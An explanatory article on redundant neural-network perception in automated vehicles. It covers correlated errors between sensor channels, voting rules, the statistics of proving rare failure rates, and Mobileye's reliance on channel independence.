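# Redundant machine-learning perception and correlated errors: reliability, safety and the cost of proof

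## Redundant perception and the two claims made for it

Machine perception is the part of a robot or an automated vehicle that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as where the road runs, what is on it and how fast each object is moving. Neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules, now do most of this, and they make errors that their designers cannot foresee in detail. Redundant perception means giving the machine two or more systems for the same job, so that one can detect a hazard that another misses. The idea comes from hardware, where engineers duplicate critical parts. Software engineers adopted it as N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the machine takes a vote on the results.

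### A pedestrian at night

A car with a camera and a lidar approaches a pedestrian on an unlit road. One neural network searches the camera images for people, and a second searches the lidar measurements. The camera image is almost black. Darkness affects the lidar much less because it sends out its own laser pulses and measures distance from the returning light.

In *TriLICT*, Zhang, Sier and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with a wheeled robot. They trained networks to mark every pixel that belongs to a car or a pedestrian, and scored the overlap between the marked area and the true one. By day, adding lidar to the camera left the scores almost unchanged. At night, the best camera-only network scored 49.0% on pedestrians, while a network with camera and lidar input scored 74.3%. On one nearly black frame, a camera-only network missed the pedestrian and marked a car that did not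 exist.

That frame contains both kinds of error that matter here. A miss is a failure to report a real hazard, and a ghost is a report of a hazard that does not exist. Both can cause crashes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, explains that after a miss the car does not respond to the danger, and after a ghost it may brake hard at high speed with another car behind it.

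Lidar also has weaknesses. Raindrops scatter the laser light and weaken the echo, and in *RESOLVE* (2026), a dataset from roadside sensors, even high-resolution lidar could miss targets at close range in rain. The hope behind redundancy is that one sensor will still work tolerably in conditions that impair the other.

But some inputs defeat several systems at once. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove three 2023 car models with automatic emergency braking towards a dummy pedestrian in the dark, and reported the results in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). When the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs, as road workers do, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed, with or without extra street lighting. The Subaru stopped in time in every run except one, in which the dummy wore the strips.

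### Counting failures

A channel is one complete perception subsystem, sensor plus software, that can detect a hazard without help from other channels. A trial is the unit in which testers count failures, such as one camera frame, one kilometre or one hour. For each trial, testers compare the channel's output with the ground truth, the correct description of the scene, which usually comes from human labelling. They record a failure indicator of 1 if the channel failed and 0 if it did not.

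A joint failure occurs when every channel that must fail to defeat the system fails in the same trial. If the Honda and Mazda systems had been two channels in one car, every run with the reflective strips would have been a joint failure. Two channels are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. The error correlation ρ is the Pearson correlation between their failure indicators. It is 0 for independent channels, 1 for channels that fail on exactly the same trials, and negative if one tends to work where the other fails.

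In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters, a toy task in which each letter is one trial. Two networks with the same design and training data classified 91.17% of letters correctly on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.71. If both networks are equally accurate, these figures imply the counts below for 10,000 letters. The counts expected from independent errors are in brackets.

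| | Network B right | Network B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Network A right** | 8,884 (8,312) | 233 (805) |
| **Network A wrong** | 233 (805) | 650 (78) |

Networks A and B each misclassify 883 letters, or 9% of the total. B also misclassifies 74% of the letters that A gets wrong. If their errors were independent, they would have 78 misclassified letters in common, but they have 650 (the bottom right cell).

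*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws up the same table for real sensors, sorting road objects by whether a camera detector, a lidar detector, both or neither found them. Pedestrians fell into the camera-only group about two and a half times as often as cars, whichever of three camera detectors the researchers used. So the camera detector finds people whom the lidar detector misses. The group that neither detector found shrank as either detector improved.

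### Designs, and which of them contain channels

Perception designers can add redundancy to the sensors, the software or both. Gottschalk and colleagues list six designs, which differ in what a tester can examine separately.

| Design | Redundancy | Separately testable parts |
|---|---|---|
| One network on one sensor | None | None |
| Several networks on one sensor | Software | The networks, which share a sensor |
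| One network that fuses all sensors | Sensors | None |
| Several networks that each fuse all sensors | Both | The networks, which share every sensor |
| One network per sensor, with later combination | Both | One channel per sensor |
| Several networks per sensor, with later combination | Both | One channel per sensor, and the networks inside it |

Several networks that share one camera are only partly separate channels. A tester can measure each network's error rate, but a dirty lens or a dark road degrades the input to all of them at once.

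The design that fuses all sensors in a single network is the easiest to mistake for redundancy, because the car visibly carries a camera and a lidar. The network can combine the sensor data at its input or, more commonly today, combine the internal features it computes from each sensor. Either way, the system has one output and one error rate, and it can only be tested as a whole. The network also may not contain a working camera detector that could take over. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the lidar input from standard fused networks and left the cameras running, mean average precision dropped to 0.0 on a scale of 100. This common detection score falls with both missed objects and false detections. The networks had come to rely on lidar during training. A modified design, trained with sensor inputs deliberately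 withheld, raised the score without lidar to as much as 34.7.

The dependence can be uneven. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), a fused network of the same family coped well with blocked cameras as long as the lidar data stayed clean. The number of sensors on a car is therefore a poor guide to how many channels it has.

Late fusion, which runs a separate network for each sensor and combines their outputs afterwards, does produce real channels. Each network's output exists before the outputs are combined, so a tester can score it alone, and it remains available if the other sensor is lost. *DecoratingFusion* (2025), which proposes fusion inside the network, describes late fusion as highly reliable for this reason, but notes that it is often less accurate and that research has largely moved on to earlier fusion.

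Mobileye is the best-known advocate of separate channels. According to its web page *True Redundancy*, the company built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, and puts both subsystems into the production vehicle. Mobileye also adds software redundancy within each subsystem. The camera subsystem, for example, detects vehicles both by recognising patterns in a single image and by triangulating between several cameras.

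### Rules for combining the channels

The designers of a car with several channels must decide how many of them have to report a hazard before the car reacts. With three channels, the rule can require at least one, at least two or all three to report it.

| Rule | Misses that defeat the system | Ghosts that cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any channel may raise the alarm | All three channels | Any one channel |
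| Majority of three | Any two channels | Any two channels |
| All must agree | Any one channel | All three channels |

In reliability engineering, a k-out-of-n system has n channels and works as long as at least k of them work. If the alarm requires reports from k channels, the car is a k-out-of-n system for real hazards, and it fails when n − k + 1 channels miss the hazard. On an empty road, a false alarm requires ghosts in k channels, so for ghosts the same car is an (n − k + 1)-out-of-n system. Lowering k makes missed hazards rarer but false alarms more frequent, and raising k does the reverse.

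If the three braking systems in the IIHS test were channels in a single car, the voting rule would determine whether the car stopped for a road worker wearing reflective strips on an unlit street. If any channel could trigger the brakes, the Subaru system would stop the car. Under a majority rule, the two systems that detect nothing would outvote it, and the car would hit the worker. But a car that brakes whenever any channel reports an obstacle also brakes for every false detection. The 2017 Mobileye paper chooses a majority of three, the one rule that treats missed and false detections alike.

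Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested the rules on up to five different detection networks that shared one camera in a driving simulator. With one network, 80.6% of the items in an average image (real objects and ghosts together) were free of error. With five, at least one network was right on 95.6% of items, but all five were right on only 62.8%. Any voting rule must score between those two figures, since no vote can correct an error that every network makes.

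A real voting rule may capture only part of that range. The first network alone had a mean average precision of 52.2. Four networks together reached 58.8 if any one could report an object, 60.9 if at least half had to agree, and 49.3 if all had to agree. The best of the four scored 58.8 on its own. So in this test, picking a better network improved the score almost as much as adding three more, and adding a fifth, weaker network lowered the score under every rule.

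### Lower failure rates and cheaper proof

Advocates of redundant perception usually make two claims together. The reliability claim is that a machine with several channels fails less often than a machine with one. The testing claim is that its makers can prove the low failure rate with far less data, because they can test each channel separately against an easier target. Mobileye makes both claims when it writes that redundancy "serves two goals": a more robust design, and separate validation of each subsystem.

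The 2017 paper sets a target of one safety-critical perception error per billion hours. Confirming that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. It argues that about 100,000 hours would be enough with separate subsystems, because the failure probabilities of independent channels multiply to a very small number. Mobileye now cites tens of thousands of hours instead of hundreds of millions.

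The reliability claim requires only weak assumptions. If either of two channels can raise the alarm on its own, the system misses a hazard only when both channels miss it, so it never misses more often than the better channel alone, whatever the error correlation. Each hazard that the better channel misses and the other reports is a gain, but the second channel also adds false alarms. In the letter experiment, one network fails on 883 letters in 10,000 and both fail on 650, about a quarter fewer, despite a correlation of 0.71.

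More networks help further. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained groups of five, each network about 91% accurate, with a mean error correlation of 0.67. At least one of the five was right on 96% of letters, so all five failed on 4%, less than half the failure rate of a single network. For letters, 96% is an upper limit on accuracy, because the machine must also choose which network's answer to use. When the researchers added up the networks' output probabilities, accuracy was 92%. A hazard alarm can come closer to the limit, because one report is enough to trigger it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work by Hatton showing that multi-version programs in conventional software can also bring useful gains in reliability even without independence.

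The testing claim needs much more, namely the number of joint failures in the bottom right cell of the table, which separate tests do not provide. Tests of networks A and B yield 883 failures each. The actual counts and the bracketed ones both match these totals, which are consistent with any number of joint failures from 0 to 883. A developer who assumed independence would report 78 joint failures per 10,000 letters when the true number is 650. The pair is still better than either network alone, but the developer would have underestimated its joint failures by a factor of about eight.

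*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines redundancy effectiveness as the share of the gain expected under independence that majority voting achieves in practice. The same ratio for the two letter networks, counting a failure only when both are wrong, is 29%. Independent errors would have meant 805 fewer failures, but the pair had only 233 fewer. For two equally reliable channels, this share equals one minus the error correlation. A low share does not mean the system is unsafe, since a group of strong but highly correlated programs can be very reliable while gaining little from redundancy.

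## Testing a single perception system for rare failures

Whether redundancy reduces the testing needed to prove reliability depends on how much testing a single channel needs. A few thousand examples are enough to estimate accurately an error rate of 9%, like that of the letter networks. Failures that may happen only once in a billion trials are much harder to measure, because a test of any practical length will usually contain none. The developer then has to work out how much a test without failures proves.

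### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a channel fails with probability p in every trial, and one trial has no influence on the next. The channel then gets through N trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is at or above the tolerable failure probability p_tol, that chance is at most (1 − p_tol)^N. The tester chooses a small number α, often 5%, and makes the test so long that an unacceptable channel would pass no more often than that:

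(1 − p_tol)^N ≤ α

For small p_tol, ln(1 − p_tol) is almost exactly −p_tol. Taking logarithms on both sides therefore gives the rule that Gottschalk and colleagues use:

N ≥ −ln(α) / p_tol

The confidence level is 1 − α. At 95% confidence, −ln(α) is about 3, so a failure-free test needs about 3/p_tol trials. Showing that a channel fails at most once in a thousand trials takes about 3,000 trials, and showing that it fails at most once in a billion takes about three billion. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% only triples the number of trials, because −ln(α) rises to about 9.2.

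A channel can still pass after a failure if the test is longer. By the same calculation, the test needs about 4.7/p_tol trials to allow one failure and 6.3/p_tol to allow two. The tester has to fix the number of trials and allowed failures beforehand, because extending a test until the count looks good enough will pass bad channels more than 5% of the time.

3/p_tol is also a minimum, since good channels often fail a test of that length. A channel twice as reliable as required has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p_tol trials without a failure. Even one ten times as reliable as required fails the test about one time in four.

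In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the US research institute RAND had already applied this to whole vehicles, treating each mile as a trial. Their benchmark was the rates for American drivers in 2013, and they calculated the test distance needed for three different claims, each at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
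|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after a failure-free test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is much larger than the first because it requires observing failures. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion.

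### From traffic deaths to labelled frames

A perception test also needs labelled data as ground truth. Gottschalk and colleagues extended the calculation from kilometres to camera frames, using data on German traffic in 2019. Each row of the table below changes the number of frames or the cost.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | Official statistics; the high figure adds an assumed factor of 10 |
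| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m | Assumption |
| Factor from the zero-failure rule | 3.0 | 9.2 | Mathematics, for a chosen confidence level |
| Safety margin over human drivers | 10 | 100 | Assumption |
| Perception's share of the tolerable risk | 1/2 | 1/10 | Assumption |
| **Labelled frames** | **1.5 trillion** | **23,000 trillion** | |
| Labelling cost per frame | €0.775 | €22.50 | 5 to 90 minutes' work at €9.19 to €15 an hour; partly assumed |
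| **Total cost** | **€1.16 trillion** | **€518,000 trillion** | |

In the low estimate, human drivers cover 250 million km per death. A car that is ten times safer may cause one death in 2.5 billion km, and if perception may use up half of that risk, its allowance is one death in 5 billion km. The zero-failure rule multiplies this by three. The test is then 15 billion km long, and one frame every 10 metres makes 1.5 trillion frames. Labelling them would cost about a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019, which was 3.5 trillion euros. (The running text of the paper puts the upper cost at 51,800 trillion euros, but its table and the multiplication both give ten times as much.)

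Only a few of these inputs are measurements: the death rate, the German minimum wage of €9.19 and the 90 minutes it can take to label every pixel of an image. The paper describes most of the others as ad hoc. Its reason for a large safety margin is that people will probably tolerate fewer deaths caused by machines than by other people. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave about 30 deaths a year in Germany, compared with about four from lightning. The high estimate is about 15,000 times the low one. The choice of confidence level accounts for a factor of three, and the assumptions account for the remaining factor of 5,000.

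The upper figures therefore mean little. The conclusion that direct proof is out of reach is much more robust, because it holds even without the most debatable assumptions. If the car only has to match human drivers and perception failures may account for all the tolerable risk, the low estimate is still 75 billion frames, which would cost about 58 billion euros. Counting injuries instead of deaths would require roughly a hundredth of the data, but it would also prove less.

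For a direct proof, Gottschalk and colleagues reject saving money by skipping frames in which nothing dangerous seems to be happening, because fatal accidents with automated driving have begun in situations that a human would have considered harmless. Automatic labelling would lower the price per frame, but even at one cent per frame the low estimate would come to 15 billion euros. The labelling software would also have to make fewer serious errors than the channel under test. If both missed the same pedestrian, the result would count as a success.

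The estimate also does not define what counts as a failure in a labelled frame. It is based on deaths, but detection networks frequently make errors in individual frames, and most of these are harmless. In the simulator test by Nagao and Machida, a single network got about a fifth of the items in an average image wrong. No network could pass a trillion-frame test that counted every such error, so testers first need a rule for deciding which errors are dangerous.

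### The Bayesian version

In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) count dangerous perception errors per hour of driving. Their example is a sensor that may make at most one such error in ten million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. They calculate that the sensor must run for 19.2 million hours without a dangerous error to give a 95% probability that it meets this target. One car driving without a break would need almost 2,200 years to complete the test.

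The zero-failure rule would require 3×10⁷ hours for the same target, and the two results also mean different things. The rule comes from significance testing, and it means that a sensor with an unacceptable error rate would pass at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a sensor that has passed is acceptable with 95% probability, because that also depends on how many bad sensors are tested. In an example from Berk and colleagues, only 20% of the tested systems meet the target, and half of those pass. Of 100 systems, 10 good ones and 4 bad ones (5% of the 80) then pass, so nearly 30% of the released systems miss the target.

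A Bayesian test gives the probability that engineers want, but it requires a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each error rate was before the test. The test data then turn the prior into the posterior distribution. For an error rate λ, Berk and colleagues use a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After x errors in t hours, a becomes a + x and b becomes b + t. They start from Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice when engineers have no earlier information, which here means a = 0.5 and b = 0. After a failure-free test, the posterior has a = 0.5 and b = t, and 95% of it lies below 1.92/t. Setting this limit equal to the target of 10⁻⁷ errors per hour gives the 1.92×10⁷ hours. A single error in those hours would raise the limit to about 2×10⁻⁷, twice the target.

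The Bayesian test is shorter only because of the prior. With a = 1 instead of 0.5, it would be exactly as long as the significance test. Berk and colleagues describe Jeffreys' prior as conservative, yet it cuts the required driving by more than a third because it gives more weight to very low error rates than the prior with a = 1. A developer who reports the smaller number should say which prior was used.

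Developers know something about a car before its first test mile. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence developers already have. In 1993 Strigini and Bev Littlewood worked through this for airliners, with a target of one accident in a billion flight hours. They found that the flying manufacturers can do before certification adds almost nothing to the confidence claimed beforehand. Strong claims therefore rest mainly on other evidence, such as the design process, and Strigini and Littlewood did not find that evidence strong enough either.

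### Frames that repeat each other

All these calculations assume that trials are independent and that the failure probability stays constant. Berk and colleagues point out that neither assumption holds for perception.

A car waiting behind a truck for ten seconds records 200 to 300 frames of the same truck. If the network recognises the truck in the first frame, it will probably recognise it in the rest, so the frames provide little more evidence than one trial. Errors also persist, since a low sun or a poorly reflecting object can disturb a sensor for several seconds. Suppose failures come in runs of 20 frames on average, which is one second at 20 frames per second. If the failure probability per frame is p_tol, a run then starts only about once every 20/p_tol frames. A failure-free test therefore needs about 60/p_tol frames instead of 3/p_tol, and a tester who treats every frame as a separate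 trial would claim a failure rate 20 times too low.

The spacing of 1 to 10 metres in the German estimate is meant to deal with this. At 50 km/h, a spacing of 10 metres discards more than nine frames in ten, which removes most near-duplicates. However, if fog lasts for 20 kilometres, the remaining frames from that stretch still all show fog.

Persistent errors are also more dangerous, because emergency braking usually responds only to information that stays consistent over several measurement cycles. An error in a single cycle seldom has consequences. Berk and colleagues therefore count runs of at least two, three or more faulty cycles. The rate of runs of at least three equals the rate of runs of at least two multiplied by the probability that a third error follows the first two. Separate runs are far enough apart to treat as nearly independent, so the formulas for rare events apply again.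 However, long runs are rarer than single errors, so the same amount of driving provides less data about them.

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the estimated risk of missing an obstacle depends on whether misses in successive frames are independent. Its example car has several frames in which to notice an obstacle before it is too late to brake. Suppose it has five, and misses the obstacle in each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing it in all five would be 10⁻¹⁵. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, and how the misses depend on each other is unknown, so Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case, in which a car that misses the obstacle in one frame misses it in all of them. The probability is then 1 in 1,000.

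### Weather and the average error rate

Rain, snow and dirt change the error rate for minutes or hours at a time. The overall rate is an average weighted by each condition's share of driving time. Berk and colleagues divide their 19.2 million test hours in the same proportions. For a region with 65% sunshine, 15% rain, 15% cloud and 5% snow, the test needs 12.48 million hours of sunshine, 2.88 million each of rain and cloud, and 0.96 million of snow.

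Getting these shares wrong can change the conclusion about whether a sensor meets its target. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁷ errors per hour, and a sensor makes 0.5×10⁻⁷ in most weather but thirty times as many in snow. It meets the target in a region without snow, but with 5% snow its average rises to 1.2×10⁻⁷ and it misses. The shares differ between regions, so a test result holds for the region whose weather the test reproduces.

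Even a correctly weighted test provides little evidence about the error rate in rare conditions. If the sensor gets through its 960,000 hours of snow without an error, those hours alone only support a rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, twenty times the target. Including sunny hours in the average doesn't reduce the risk to someone driving in snow.

### Software updates and growing fleets

A failure-free test record applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Vaicenavicius and colleagues note that changing most modules of an automated driving system means, in principle, repeating the entire road test. A retrained network may correct a known error and introduce a new one, and the earlier test miles cannot rule that out. Developers who release software every few months would never finish a test that takes years. Strigini and colleagues have worked on ways to carry some confidence over from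 one version to the next, but strong claims remain hard to prove.

Fleets are now much larger than the one Kalra and Paddock assumed. Their 100 cars would drive about 22 million miles a year. The robotaxi company Waymo says it now drives over 4 million miles a week, almost ten times that rate. Its total without a human driver rose from more than 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June. At Waymo's current rate, the 275 million miles that would take the 100-car fleet 12.5 years would take little more than one year.

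Waymo's fleet has driven more than enough miles to compare its rate of common crashes with that of human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 0.01 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, against 0.21. An independent study of about 50 million miles, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. But at the 2013 American average, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so the fleet has only just driven far enough for even a record of no deaths to begin to be evidence of safety. Driving the 15 billion km in the low German estimate would take the fleet about 45 years at its current pace, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

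A larger fleet could drive the distance faster, but someone would have to approve it before that evidence existed. In the exchange that led to Strigini's message, the software researcher Derek Jones objected that 100,000 cars, each driving one hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before it begins. The fleet's record could show only afterwards that approval was right. Waymo similarly uses a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, to decide whether each software release is ready, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

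Crash records also measure the performance of the whole car rather than its perception alone. If a network overlooks a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the miss won't appear in crash statistics. Conversely, a car with flawless perception can still be hit from behind, and 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, which the company counts regardless of fault. To estimate one channel's failure probability from fleet miles, someone still has to find the missed objects and false detections in the recordings.

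The miles also cover only the conditions in which the fleet drove. Waymo's main cities get almost no snow, and its published comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets, not freeways. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways after three entered an active construction closure, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Similar incidents in May had already led to corrective changes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from earlier miles.

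## What redundancy would gain if errors were independent

A developer cannot test a perception system for long enough to demonstrate a rate of one fatal error in five billion kilometres, but could demonstrate a rate of one in 70,000 kilometres. If two channels failed independently, demonstrating the 70,000-kilometre rate for each would be enough to establish the five-billion-kilometre rate for the pair.

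### The product rule

Suppose a system has n channels, each channel fails with probability p in a trial, and the system fails only if all of them fail in the same trial. For missed hazards, this describes a car in which any channel can raise the alarm. If the channels fail independently, the system's failure probability is the product of theirs:

p_system = pⁿ

The system meets its target if pⁿ is at most p_tol. Each channel therefore only has to meet a much easier one:

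p ≤ p_tol^(1/n)

If two channels fail independently and the system fails only when both do, the failure rate allowed for each channel is the square root of the system target. A system target of one failure in a million trials then requires only one in a thousand from each channel. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failure-free trials per channel, instead of three million for the whole system. The reduction in testing grows as the target gets stricter, and a system target of one in a trillion requires one in a million from each channel.

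A developer who runs several tests also has several chances to pass a bad channel. Gottschalk and colleagues allow for this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk α equally among the tests. Each channel then needs

N ≥ −ln(α/n) / p_tol^(1/n)

trials without a failure. At 95% confidence, the correction raises the factor of 3.0 in the zero-failure rule to 3.7 for two channels and 4.1 for three. It is a cautious choice. An unacceptable pair must contain at least one channel that misses its own target, and that channel passes at most 5% of the time even without the correction.

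The table applies the rule to the low estimate for German traffic, in which perception may cause one death in 5 billion km. The frame totals come from Gottschalk and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from their inputs.

| Channels | Tolerable failure rate per channel | Failure-free test per channel | Labelled frames, all channels | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One in 5 billion km | 15 billion km | 1.5 trillion | €1.16 trillion |
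| 2 | One in 71,000 km | 261,000 km | 52.2 million | €40 million |
| 3 | One in 1,710 km | 5,120 km | 1.54 million | €1.2 million |

A car driving nonstop at 50 km/h would cover 261,000 km in about seven months. The published total for three channels leaves out the Bonferroni correction. Including it changes little, as each channel then needs 7,000 km and the total is 2.1 million frames.

The high estimate falls from 23,000 trillion frames to 98.9 billion with two channels and 1.95 billion with three. (Gottschalk and colleagues calculate these reductions with 250 million km per death, although the high estimate itself assumes 2.5 billion. Using 2.5 billion throughout would give about 31 billion and 420 million frames.)

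Almost all of the saving comes from the second channel. In the low estimate, a third channel would save another 50 million frames, or about €39 million in labelling. The developer would have to weigh that against the cost of building another perception system and fitting it to every car.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which become more frequent under this rule as channels are added. If each of three channels produced a dangerous false detection as often as it is allowed to miss a hazard, once in 1,710 km, the car would brake unnecessarily about every 570 km.

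### Mobileye's derivation for a majority vote

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* deals with both kinds of error and does not require full independence. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who wrote the paper, expect society to accept driverless cars only if they are a thousand times safer. They therefore set a target of 10⁻⁹ safety-critical errors per hour.

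For every pair of channels in their majority vote of three, they assume

P(both fail) ≤ c · P(one fails) · P(the other fails)

where c is the dependence factor, the joint failure probability divided by what independence would give. Independent channels have c = 1, and channels that tend to fail together have a larger c. A pair that fails together less often than independent channels also satisfies the condition, so the paper calls it "one side" approximate independence.

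The vote misses a hazard when at least two channels miss it. Three channels form three pairs. If each channel misses with a probability of at most p, each pair misses together with a probability of at most c·p², and the chance that at least one pair does so cannot exceed the sum, 3·c·p². The same steps give 3·c·p² for ghosts. The probability of either error is therefore at most

6·c·p²

The bound needs no assumption about all three channels failing at once, because the pairs already include those trials. Voting guards against both misses and ghosts, but its error probability falls with p² instead of p³ because two wrong channels can outvote the third.

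With c = 1 and a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, p is 1.3×10⁻⁵, so each channel may make one dangerous miss and one dangerous ghost in about 77,000 hours. This is why the paper claims that a developer needs on the order of 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹. That figure is rough, and the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence would require about 230,000 hours per channel. This is still less than a ten-thousandth of the hours the same rule would require to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ directly.

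Mobileye also expects to reuse its data. Its engineers argue that a car's driving decisions have only a minor effect on what its sensors detect, so they can record sensor data while people drive and run each new version of the perception software on the recordings. This largely solves the problem of retesting, because a software update no longer needs a new test drive. However, a team that keeps correcting the errors it finds in one recording will slowly fit its software to that recording, and the results will become a less reliable guide to performance on the road.

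### Why different sensors might err at different times

The result now depends on c, and the 2017 paper gives physical reasons to expect c to be small. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects. Metal doesn't affect cameras in this way, but rain and fog impair them.

Camera and lidar are a harder case, because fog, heavy rain and snow affect both. Mobileye argues that they fail differently, since the camera may miss an object while the lidar may report one that isn't there when particles in the air reflect its pulses. A miss in one channel and a false detection in the other do not count as a joint failure, because the vote counts the two kinds of error separately.

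The paper also argues that a false emergency stop does little harm in thick fog, because the car will already be moving slowly. An impaired channel such as the lidar will have signaled that driving fast would be dangerous.

These arguments are sensible but incomplete. The one about camera and lidar depends on each sensor making only one kind of error in bad weather, but lidar also misses objects in rain, as the RESOLVE roadside data showed. If camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian in a downpour, they outvote the radar even if it is working well. In the fog argument, a majority vote would ignore a warning from the lidar alone, so a second channel must also detect the fog.

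### True Redundancy

True Redundancy, Mobileye's later design, replaces the three voting channels with two subsystems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each has to detect everything that matters and build its own complete model of the surroundings.

Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, derives the target from a taxi operator's needs in *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*. American drivers cover 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about 6 million accidents with injuries. At an assumed average of 10 miles per hour, that is one accident in roughly 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day, would total 500,000 hours a day. If the cars were ten times better than human drivers, the fleet would still have an accident every day, which Shashua considers unbearable for the operator. If they were a thousand times better, it would have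 one about every quarter. Shashua takes this thousandfold improvement as the minimum, so the perception system has to run for 50 million hours between failures.

Shashua compares the two channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket. The chance that both crash at the same moment is probably the product of their separate chances. According to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), validation would take tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions.

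If the trial is one hour, the product rule gives the larger contrast on Mobileye's product page, the one with hundreds of millions of hours. For a system that may fail once in 50 million hours, each channel may fail once in about 7,100 hours, the square root of 50 million. With the Bonferroni correction, the failure-free test takes about 26,000 hours per channel, compared with 150 million hours to test the whole system directly.

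Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, makes the same case on behalf of Intel, which then owned Mobileye. Two independent channels that each fail once in 10⁴ hours would give a system that fails once in 10⁸ hours, and 100 test cars could prove the rate for one channel in a few months. Weast also proposes counting a perception error as a failure only if it could prevent the car from keeping the safe distances, or making the responses to danger, that Mobileye's formal driving rules prescribe. This makes the target easier to reach, because errors such as overlooking an object 50 metres from the road would not count.

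Weast treats ghosts (false detections) mainly as a matter of comfort, arguing that a car braking for no reason causes no crash if the driver behind keeps a safe distance. The 2017 paper counts them as dangerous. The difference matters more with two channels than with three, because two channels cannot form a majority. With two, the product rule applies only to misses if either channel alone can make the car brake, or only to ghosts if both must report a hazard first. Mobileye's later Primary-Guardian-Fallback design adds another system to decide which channel to follow.

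The two-channel design has advantages that do not depend on the arithmetic. If one channel stops working, Mobileye expects the other to keep driving, whereas a car with a single fused system would have to stop. The company can also sell the camera channel separately as a driver-assistance product. Mobileye's own planned robotaxi service also uses sensing systems that operate in parallel and check one another, according to Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

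### Is independence assumed or shown?

The Ars Technica article *Intel’s Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars* (2018) objected that the calculation rests on an unproven premise. Mobileye multiplied two rates of one error in 30,000 hours to get one in about a billion. That works only if the lidar and radar are no more likely to err in a scene where the cameras err than in any other. The article accepts that different sensors have different weaknesses, but calls it a much bigger step to treat their failures as completely uncorrelated. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Mobileye for publishing its assumptions but wanted someone to "demonstrate they are true in practice, not just assume them".

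Mobileye has a good reply to part of this. Its derivation requires only a limit on c, not complete independence. To keep 6·c·p² at the target as c increases, p must fall by a factor of √c, and each channel's test must grow by the same factor. If c is 100, meaning two channels fail together a hundred times as often as independent ones would, each channel must be ten times better and its test ten times longer, but about a million hours of testing would still replace a billion.

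The reply doesn't include a value for c. The 2017 paper supports its assumption with examples of how sensors behave, not with a count of joint failures, and its figure of 10⁵ holds only if c is close to 1. For the two letter networks, c is about 8, and the same error correlation produces a far larger c when failures are rare. Mobileye's later descriptions make a stronger claim than the derivation because they omit c. On its safety page, Mobileye puts "independence" in quotation marks and writes that separating the sensor types increases it, but then calculates the chance of missing an object by simply multiplying the individual chances. That calculation requires actual independence, not just an increase in it, so Koopman's demand still applies.

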